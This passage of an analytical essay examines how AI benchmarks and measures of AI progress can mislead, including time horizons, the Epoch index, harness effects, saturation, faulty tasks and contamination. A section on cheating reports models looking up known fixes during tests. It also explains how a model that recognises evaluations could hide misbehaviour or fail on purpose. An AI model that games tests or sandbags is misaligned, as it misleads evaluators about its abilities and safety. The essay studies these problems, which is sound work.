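Witkin replies that the errors aren't uniform. A very short task takes everyone about the same time, but an expert might finish a long one far sooner than METR's testers did. We can estimate the effect from METR's figures, which rise from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3, or 11.7 doublings. If the shortest times are right and the longest are five times too long, there were really 9.4 doublings, and the doubling time rises from seven months to nearly nine. If the longest are 18 times too long, it rises to about 11 months. Witkin is right that uneven errors would make progress look faster than it was, but with errors of this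 size most of the doublings remain, so they don't support his conclusion that we can learn almost nothing from the graph.

He is also right that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact. Kwa and colleagues separately tested the effect of random errors in the times, which made little difference to the trend, according to Kwa's note. But that test can't detect a bias that affects all the long tasks in the same way, and most of those tasks have no human times.

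Finally, some models' training data may have included the tasks. Witkin identified 35 of the suite's 46 groups of HCAST tasks. Of those 35, he found that 11 had published solutions and another ten had published tasks without solutions. The models did about as well as expected on the unpublished problems from METR's own software, which is some evidence against a large effect. But METR tried only a handful of these problems, with three models.

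### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI needs no human testers. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI wrote with two researchers from Google DeepMind and with that company's funding, describes the method. It gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and assumes that

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

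Epoch AI's curve has the same shape as METR's. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. But METR sets each task's difficulty in advance, based on how long humans take to complete it, while Epoch AI estimates difficulty and capability together from the scores. One model's rating can therefore change when Epoch AI adds results for other models.

The method can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. Suppose model X scores 50% on an old benchmark, and model Y scores 88% on the old benchmark and 50% on a new one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 1, Y is two units more capable than X, and the new benchmark is two units harder than the old one. If model Z then scores 88% on the new benchmark, it is two units above Y and therefore four above X. This comparison of X and Z depends on having Y's scores on both benchmarks.

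The paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about one-fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. A computer finds the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and slopes that best fit these scores.

An example with invented numbers shows why old benchmarks help little in comparing new models. Model A has a capability of 6, model B has a capability of 7, and all the slopes are 1.

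| Benchmark | Difficulty | Model A | Model B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 99.33% | 99.75% | 0.4 |
| Well matched | 6.5 | 37.8% | 62.2% | 24.5 |
| Very hard | 12 | 0.25% | 0.67% | 0.4 |

The difference in capability is the same in each row. The resulting gap in scores is obvious on the well-matched benchmark, but on an easy benchmark of 500 questions it is only two questions, which could easily be chance. Mistakes in the answer key make the models even harder to compare. If 2% of the easy benchmark's official answers are wrong, the two models will score about 97.3% and 97.8%. From these scores alone, the formula would give them capabilities of about 4.6 and 4.8, so both would look much weaker than they are and nearly equal.

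When every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, nobody can tell whether it is slightly or far too hard for them. The paper says its difficulty estimates for the newest of these benchmarks are probably too high.

ECI's units have no natural meaning. The paper sets the difficulty of WinoGrande, the test of ambiguous sentences, to 0 and its slope to 1, and measures everything else relative to those values. The published index uses a different scale with larger numbers. Epoch AI describes an ECI value as abstract, and publishes curves that convert it back into expected scores on particular benchmarks. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 isn't really the same amount of intelligence as the step from 85 to 100. A straight line on an ECI chart shows steady progress on the formula's scale, but it doesn't show that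 models became more useful by the same amount each year.

To check the index against time horizons, the researchers fitted a relationship between the two measures on about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in horizons on a logarithmic scale, whereas the typical single benchmark accounted for 62%. This is encouraging because METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, while Epoch AI estimates difficulty without using human times. But both measures rise strongly with a model's release date, so they would largely agree even if they measured rather different things.

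The paper also used the index to check whether progress had sped up, and found that the best models had improved nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as before. When the researchers ran the same procedure on simulated data with no change of speed, it still detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate further. METR's horizons also seemed to grow faster from 2024, which makes the finding more believable.

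### Why one number works, and what it hides

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI found that they do. It compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, using a correlation that equals 1 when the order is identical and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types.

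Part of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Almost any benchmark will rank a model from 2025 above one from 2019, and Epoch AI notes that benchmarks covering a wide range of release dates tend to show higher correlations for this reason. Similarly, taller schoolchildren know more words because both height and vocabulary increase with age, but height is a poor predictor of vocabulary among ten-year-olds. The high correlations are therefore good evidence that models have improved broadly, but weaker evidence that the better of two current models on one test will also be better on another.

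Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined what a general factor leaves unexplained in benchmark scores. It used principal component analysis, which finds a few weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination gave positive weight to all the main benchmarks and accounted for about half of the variation. The second accounted for much less and was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored highly on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Most of them were versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness".

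The essay offers two explanations for the general factor. Models may have one underlying ability that improves everything they do, or they may have many separate abilities that rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. The scores would look much the same either way. But a high index should predict good performance on work that no benchmark covers if there is one underlying ability, whereas it may predict very little about that work if developers improve each ability separately. The essay takes Claudiness as slight evidence for separate abilities, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at mathematics as a result.

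Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one earlier study found a single factor and another found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. The blog attributes the disagreement mainly to changes in the models tested and to overly narrow sets of benchmarks. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard and concluded that benchmarks are more closely related than current reporting implies. They also found substantial measurement noise in the combined scores, so small differences in rank can be meaningless even if a general factor is real.

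A general factor doesn't imply a wide range of abilities either. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone has. A group of models could show a strong general factor even if they were all very bad at something nobody had tested.

The index also hides differences that matter to users. If it covered equal numbers of coding and vision benchmarks, a model that rates 9 for coding and 3 for vision could have about the same index as one that rates 6 for both, but a software company should choose the first and a company that inspects photographs should choose the second. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found milder cases of this. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs. On GeoBench,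 a test that uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better.

The choice of benchmarks also affects the result. According to the paper itself, its collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. The method also treats each benchmark as a unit, so splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without any model answering new questions.

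### The same model on two harnesses

Both measures also rely on scores depending more on the model than on the test conditions. In September 2026, OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark with one harness and 99.9% with another. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal, and is scored on how many actions it needs compared with people.

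The dispute over harnesses began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored only 7.8% in the official results. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced part of the low score to the harness. After every action, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, leaving only a record of past moves and brief notes. When that record grew too long, it deleted the oldest part too. Letting the model keep its reasoning and summarise old material, as OpenAI's products do, raised its score on the benchmark's public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

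OpenAI had an obvious interest in arguing that the official score understated its model's ability, but the explanation is plausible, since anyone would struggle to learn a game while forgetting their thoughts after every move. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, now publishes results from both kinds of harness, as in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every company's models the same simple interface, and a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The other harness uses memory features designed by the model's developer. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do. With OpenAI's features, it scored at least 96.7% on every setting, including the one with no extra reasoning.

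The standard harness is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, and the other is closer to what a customer will experience. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. OpenAI gave Astra's 99.9% in the opening summary of its launch announcement without mentioning the harness. *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW, reports that many people then compared this figure with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW admits that it had made the same comparison. Of the 92 points between those two scores, 55 separate the two models on the standard harness, and the other 37 come from giving Astra a different harness.

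A difference like this could badly distort a combined index. If ARC-AGI-3 had a slope of 1 in the ECI formula, a score of 62.7% would put Astra's capability 0.5 units above the benchmark's difficulty, and 99.9% would put it 6.9 units above. One advantage of combining many tests is that results from other benchmarks would reduce the error. But those results have inconsistencies too, because Epoch AI runs only some of the benchmarks itself under consistent conditions and takes the rest from outside sources that often used different harnesses for different models.

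METR chooses a suitable harness for each model and adjusts it on a separate set of practice tasks, so a rise in the time horizon can reflect better harnesses as well as better models.

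## What happens to a test as models improve?

A benchmark can lose much of its meaning as models improve, even if its tasks and harness stay the same. Leading models may solve nearly all the tasks, and many of those they still fail may be faulty. Questions and answers also spread online and end up in training data. Capable models also find ways to pass the test that its designers didn't intend.

### Saturation

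Epoch AI created the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath because older tests no longer separated the leading models well. Over 60 mathematicians contributed to it, and at its release in November 2024 the best models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In July 2025 Epoch AI added Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems. Most of the people who wrote them were professors or postdoctoral researchers, who each did a few weeks of research and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades. It declared Tier 4 saturated fourteen months after adding it.

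| Model | Score on Tier 4 | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch (July 2025) | about 5% | original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | corrected |
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.2% | corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

The scores for GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The others come from *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site 量子位. Epoch AI corrected the test in June 2026, which raised scores, so better models explain only part of the jump from 38% to 83%.

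Epoch AI declared the tier saturated after Astra solved the only problem in it that no AI had solved. The count includes a problem if any model solved it in any attempt, and no single run solved them all.

The test can now hardly rank the top models. Epoch AI keeps 41 of the 43 remaining problems private, and the scores of Astra and Claude Fable 5 correspond to solving 40 and 37 of them. The 95% Wilson interval for 40 out of 41 runs from about 87% to nearly 100%, which includes Fable's score. Even a far better model than Astra could solve only one more problem. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* notes that METR's task suite has reached a similar ceiling. The old results still show that AI can answer questions of this kind, but the test can measure little further progress.

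### Linking a saturated test to its successor

Benchmarks used to set problems in plain text that had easily graded answers and that human experts could solve in a few hours. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that a useful new test of reasoning has to give up at least one of these features or set problems that are too hard for human experts. For example, Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best models scored around 40%. This tests vision as well as reasoning, so the scores can't simply extend a series from text-only tests.

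*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, tests models on 68 conjectures that no human expert had solved as of August 2026. The conjectures come from a public list of problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Anyone who followed only the best AI score in mathematics would see it fall from 98% to 3%, although no model had got worse.

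The Epoch Capabilities Index can link two tests through models that took both, but the link is weak unless some models score in the middle range on each. With a slope of 1 in the index's formula, a model that solves $k$ out of $n$ problems has a capability $C$ that differs from the test's difficulty $D$ by

$$C - D = \ln\frac{k}{n-k}$$

Astra solved 40 of 41 Tier 4 problems, which puts it 3.7 units above that test, and two of 68 FrontierMath Erdős problems, which puts it 3.5 units below that one. FrontierMath Erdős is therefore 7.2 units harder than Tier 4. If Astra had missed one more Tier 4 problem, the difference would have been 6.5 units. If it had missed none, the formula would have divided by zero and given no answer.

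GPT-5.4 Pro's scores link Tier 4 to the easier problems in Tiers 1–3 much more reliably. It scored 38% on Tier 4 and 50% on Tiers 1–3, which makes Tier 4 about half a unit harder. One more or one fewer correct answer on Tier 4 would change this estimate by less than 0.1. The link is reliable because Epoch AI introduced Tier 4 while models were still far from saturating the older tiers. With enough such overlaps, the method gives sensible results. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the estimated capabilities of successive models rose roughly in a straight line over time, even though the formula does not use dates.

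A precise link still assumes that both tests measure the same ability. Tier 4 requires only a final answer. Jay Pantone, a mathematician at Marquette University who wrote the last problem that AI solved, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. Such shortcuts can produce a correct answer but not the complete proof that FrontierMath Erdős requires. A model could therefore improve a lot on one test and very little on the other.

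### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench consists of real problems that people reported and programmers fixed in open-source software. The model receives the report and the code from before the fix, and must write a fix that passes checks it can't see. In 2024 OpenAI had three software engineers review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard test for new models. By early 2026 the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI investigated whether the cause was the models or the tasks.

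OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the tasks, was that solutions had to match details that were not in the instructions. In one task, a program must recognise type hints in Python code, but the checks require a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the checks covered extra features. For example, one task describes a single fault but has checks for three.

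The 59.4% applies only to the tasks that were difficult for o3. It comes to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If the other tasks are sound, a model that follows the instructions fully should score at most about 84%, only three points above the record at the time. OpenAI competes with the other companies whose models are tested on this benchmark, but the tasks are public, so anyone can check its examples.

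Faulty tasks cause the most trouble near the top of the scale. If a share $e$ of the tasks is impossible to pass by doing correct work, and a model scores $s$, then the share of its failures that come from faulty tasks is

$$\frac{e}{1-s}$$

If 10% of a test's tasks are faulty and models fail all of them, those tasks account for one in eight failures by a model that scores 20%, but two in three by a model that scores 85%. The stronger model's failures are therefore mainly evidence of flaws in the test. Test designers can make the problem worse by keeping the questions that models get wrong, because a question with a wrong official answer looks hard. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the research organisation FutureHouse found wrong or misleading answers to about 29% of the biology and chemistry questions in Humanity's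 Last Exam, a set of difficult questions. The experts who reviewed the questions for the exam had spent only a few minutes on each.

FrontierMath had the same issue. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records in its change log that the organisation fixed two faulty problems in January 2026. Only versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 Pro gained from the first fix, and only two versions of GPT-5.2 gained from the second. GPT-5.2 Pro gained from both, which raised its score by about four percentage points. Weaker models couldn't solve the problems even after they were fixed, so the faults had hidden part of the best model's lead.

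A much larger correction followed. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), a researcher pooled 127 runs by different models on Tiers 1–3 and found that 57% of the problems had been solved at least once. The researcher estimated that running the same models repeatedly would never solve more than 70%. Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems, but to be safe the researcher assumed that errors explained 10 of the other 30 percentage points, and concluded that the remaining 20% of problems were probably out of reach for the models of the time.

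Eight months later, Epoch AI addressed errors in 42% of all the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Some of these errors may have been too small to stop a model from succeeding, so we can't tell how many of the supposedly unreachable problems were faulty. But the estimate of what AI couldn't do relied on a 10% allowance for errors, which seemed cautious but was far too low.

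### Contamination and training towards the test

Contamination happens when a test's questions or answers get into a model's training data. OpenAI noticed it on SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff had judged almost impossible. One task, from the web software Django, required a new parameter called `edit_only` that the instructions didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered roughly which version of Django had introduced the parameter. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen over the previous six months. Earlier models may have remembered some of these tasks too, so contamination may not explain all of the rise, but it could explain a large part.

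OpenAI then used GPT-5 to prompt three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task to test what they had memorized. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the task word for word. This is strong evidence that contamination was widespread across companies, but it doesn't show how many points each model gained from it, because a model may have memorized the answer to a task it could have solved anyway.

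A developer can also raise a score without seeing the test, by training the model on many tasks of the same kind. This training may improve the model's real ability too. For example, a model that practises on thousands of software faults may become better at fixing software. The score becomes misleading when the model learns habits that help with the test more than with real work, such as guessing what an automatic check will cover. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, attribute saturation both to real improvement and to the likely presence of test questions in training data. A rising score alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

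Evaluators can look for leaked answers by comparing a model's scores on problems its developer has seen and problems it hasn't. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 of the original version. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those and 42% of the other 53. On Tier 4, it did better on the problems OpenAI didn't have, solving 55% of those 20 and 25% of the 28 that OpenAI had. Epoch AI found neither difference statistically significant. The comparison is weak because so few problems were withheld. The margin of error on the first difference is about 15 points, so leaked answers could have added ten points to the score without evaluators being able to detect it this way.

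This method can't detect training towards the test either, because practice on similar problems helps equally with seen and unseen ones. A new test of the same ability that removes the familiar material reveals more. In OpenAI's results, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, but only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. The new version may also be harder in other ways, so the 61-point gap isn't a direct measure of contamination. But someone who saw only the 100% would greatly overestimate how well the model handles new vulnerabilities.

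### Cheating and evaluation awareness

A model can also pass by looking up the answer during the test. SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark, uses changes that programmers have already made to real software, so the solution may be online or in the software's stored history. Researchers at Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, had an AI agent examine models' attempts. Hyrax (2026), another software company, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the fix in 63% of the tasks it passed. When Cursor blocked access to the history and restricted internet access, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

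The two figures suggest that cheating raised the score by much less than its frequency would imply. The model looked up answers to tasks worth about 55 percentage points, but its score fell by only 14 when it couldn't look them up. It could apparently pass about three-quarters of those tasks anyway, through its own work or from memory. Some of the 14 points may have come from legitimate uses of the internet, such as reading documentation. Programmers can look things up at work too, but they can't look up the fix for a fault that nobody has fixed yet. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from the software's history.

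Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is taking a test. While GPT-5.2 worked on the Django task, it wrote in its reasoning, "Hidden tests will check new behavior." Evaluation awareness matters little for a simple test of ability if the model tries its best, but much more when evaluators want to know how a model behaves in ordinary use.

Suppose a model misbehaves in a share $r$ of situations, but never when it recognises a test, which it does in a share $a$ of the test runs. Evaluators will then observe a rate of

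$$m = (1-a)\,r$$

If evaluators see misbehaviour in 1% of runs and the model recognises 20% of the tests, the true rate is 1.25%. If it recognises 90%, the true rate is 10%. If it recognises all of them, the evaluators will see no misbehaviour, whatever the model does elsewhere. They can count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning, but this gives only a minimum for the share of tests it recognises, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

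A model that recognises a test might fail on purpose, so evaluation awareness also weakens the conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Cheating mainly weakens the conclusion that a model has an ability. Both problems are relevant to Christiano's argument for evaluations, because companies that trust a misleading result may choose safeguards that don't work.

### Do audits make up for these problems?

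Supporters of evaluations can reply that repeated public testing exposed many of these faults. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified because scores on it had stopped rising quickly. While testing models, OpenAI also found more errors in FrontierMath than it expected. Epoch AI then started its own audit, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to check. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* points out that better models make flaws easier to find. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, and his colleague Tom Adamczewski argue that saturation is less alarming than it seems and discuss how AI can help create new tests faster.

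Corrections can also preserve much of what people learned from the old scores. The news aggregator Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* quotes Epoch AI as finding that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. Epoch AI also tested some older models on the corrected version, so readers can compare them with new ones. The corrections would have changed little for people who had used FrontierMath only to rank models, but anyone who had used it to judge what AI couldn't do would have had to reconsider.

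SWE-bench Pro is a less encouraging case. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but had withdrawn the recommendation by early July because an audit suggested that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. AI agents supervised by a researcher counted 200 broken tasks, and software engineers counted 249. Both groups examined only the 286 tasks that an automatic filter had flagged, so there may be more broken tasks among the other 445.

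Before the new audit, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Most of the broken tasks reject correct solutions, though some accept incomplete ones. Roughly a quarter of all tasks in the benchmark reject correct solutions, so a model that only followed the instructions would score about 75%. The best models had already passed that level, so some of their successes probably came from remembering answers, looking them up or guessing the checks' unstated requirements.

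Earlier action might have helped. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an outsider's audit of the whole benchmark, which found that 15–24% of the tasks were unsolvable. Public testing made the audit possible, but the benchmark's maintainers did not reply when the outsider reported the findings to them.

Audits also tend to come late. While models score 20%, their failures look like ordinary limitations, so few people have a reason to spend months checking the tasks. People start checking when scores stop rising or the remaining failures look odd, but by then the benchmark is near the end of its useful life. For most of that life, readers have to judge the scores without knowing how many tasks are faulty.

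Correcting tasks doesn't show that they measure the right ability either. Bean and colleagues, who drew their 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language technology, warn that weak links between tasks and the abilities they are supposed to measure can misdirect research and policy. They published a checklist to help benchmark designers address this before release. Epoch AI could correct every answer in FrontierMath and still not know whether a high-scoring model would be good at mathematical research.

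It's also hard to protect a test from contamination and open it to audit at the same time. Anyone can inspect the public tasks in SWE-bench, but AI companies can also train on them. Epoch AI keeps nearly all of FrontierMath private, which makes leaks less likely but leaves very few people able to find its errors. Apart from Epoch AI, OpenAI was unusually well placed to notice errors, because it funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems.

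## Do higher scores mean that models do more useful work?

Even a benchmark with correct answers, fair grading and no leaks wouldn't show how much useful work a model gets done. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the mismatch between test results and real-world performance the "evaluation gap". According to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, the gap can arise because test results are inflated, for example by contamination or cheating, or because test conditions differ from those of real use. When the conditions differ, even a score that isn't inflated can overstate how useful the model will be.

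### METR's trials with software developers

The most direct way to measure usefulness is to let people use AI for some of their work and not for the rest. METR did this in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Random choice makes the two sets of tasks about equally hard on average, so a difference in working time can be attributed to AI.

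The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but METR's results, published in July 2025, showed that tasks took 19% longer with AI. Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had sped them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*). The trial tested experienced developers using early-2025 models on software they knew well, so it is weak evidence about beginners or today's models. But it showed that people who use AI at work can be wrong about whether it saves them time.

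METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) published the results in February, alongside those of the first trial.

| Developers | Period | Change in working time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten from the original trial | from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
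| 47 new developers | from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both newer intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. Bowley corrected posts that presented the figure for the ten returning developers as proof of an 18% productivity boost. METR considers the data very weak evidence about the size of the change, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

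More developers than before refused to join the study because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30% to 50% said they didn't submit some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length. AI would save 5% of the time on seven of them and 50% on the other three. The overall saving would be 18.5%, but if she submits only the first seven tasks to the trial, the measured saving will be 5%. Random assignment can't correct this because it happens after she has submitted her tasks.

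Other problems probably also hid some of the benefit. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest ones, work without AI would look faster than it was. Others worked on something else while an AI agent was busy, which made it hard to tell how long the agent's task had taken them. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made working without AI less attractive.

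METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its figures. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside re-analysis, calculated a speed-up of about 20% using assumptions deliberately chosen to favour a large effect. This gives some idea of how far selection might have distorted the result, but is not intended as a best guess. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) goes further than the February update and says the data suggest a "material acceleration", without giving a figure.

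The trial became harder to run as developers came to value AI more. Their reluctance to work without AI is some evidence that it had become more useful, though developers in the first trial also liked AI and worked more slowly with it. METR is now considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments that assign each person to use AI for all tasks or none. Assigning people this way would stop them from holding back particular tasks, but even more AI enthusiasts would refuse to take part.

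### The same code graded by machine and by people

A model that scores well may still not save time, partly because somebody has to make its code fit to use. In March, METR (2026) published a study that isolates this problem by asking whether software maintainers would accept fixes that pass the automatic checks of SWE-bench Verified.

Four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 repairs that five AI models had made for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. METR also gave them 47 repairs that people had written and the projects had accepted, without saying which repairs people had written. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so reviewers evidently disagree a good deal about what is good enough. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted gets an adjusted rate of 50%.

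After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rates still averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the repairs that passed the automatic checks. Some of these had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, which a colleague could fix. Others broke different parts of the program or didn't solve the reported problem.

The adjustment is imprecise because it relies on only 47 repairs. The 95% Wilson interval around 68% runs from about 54% to 80%, so the model with a raw rate of 34% could have an adjusted rate anywhere between 43% and 63%. METR's published margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But the gap doesn't depend on the adjustment, and is larger without it, at 35 points.

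METR assumed that maintainers would reject every repair that failed the automatic checks. It tested this on repairs for 27 tasks and found only one where the checks had rejected good work. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark found many more tasks whose checks reject working code. If OpenAI's finding is more accurate, automatic grading also misses some useful repairs and the real gap is smaller than 24 points.

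The study compares two graders and doesn't show the best that the models could do. Each model had one attempt and couldn't respond to criticism, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR expects that better instructions would remove many of the style problems.

It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose by 9.6 points a year less than the automatic score, but when METR included only models that held the record when they were released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. A reader can be fairly confident that automatic scores overstated how much of this code was ready to use, but not that they overstated how quickly the models improved.

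### Tests that resemble paid work

Some benchmarks try to avoid the problem by using real work and human judges. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, uses tasks that experienced professionals in 44 occupations drew from their own work, such as writing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals compare the model's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced a month later, consists of 240 complete freelance projects, including video production, architecture and game design. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

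When GDPval launched, judges rated the best model's work as good as or better than the expert's in just under half of the comparisons. The best AI agent on the Remote Labor Index completed six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. Both figures are over a year old and would badly understate what current models can do. The contrast is still informative, because someone who had read about only one of the benchmarks could have concluded either that AI was about to match professionals or that it could do almost none of their work.

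Much of the difference comes from what counts as a task in each test. GDPval gives the model a well-defined piece of work with the necessary files, while a freelance project can require many connected pieces in several formats, and one unusable file can make the whole delivery unacceptable. If a project has ten parts and a model does each one acceptably 70% of the time, independently of the others, it will complete the project 2.8% of the time. At 90% per part, it will complete the project 35% of the time. Scores on a test of whole projects can therefore stay near zero through years of improvement and then rise quickly.

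In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus guessed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos, then the leader on METR's chart, would score under 20% on the Remote Labor Index and perhaps under 10%. He called this a strong intuition, so it isn't evidence of how the model would do. METR suspects that its findings about maintainers also apply to Artificial Analysis's version of GDPval, where work that wins a comparison may still need changes before anyone can use it.

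### Success rates inside OpenAI

AI companies can observe what happens when their staff give agents real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

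The rates vary widely between kinds of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, give further figures from the same report. The table combines them with OpenAI's own. The categories may overlap, since some are broad and others are specific tasks.

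| Kind of work at OpenAI | Success without human help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

A low success rate doesn't make an agent useless. Suppose a task takes a researcher a time $T$, the agent succeeds with probability $p$, and instructing it and checking the result takes a time $c$. If the researcher does the task herself whenever the agent fails, her expected time is $c + (1-p)T$. Using the agent saves time if

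$$c < pT$$

For a three-hour task with a 46% success rate, she saves time if she spends less than 83 minutes on instructions and checking. At March's rate of 23%, the limit was 41 minutes. This assumes that she notices every failure. According to TechRadar, OpenAI found that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct. $c$ increases when such mistakes are harder to spot.

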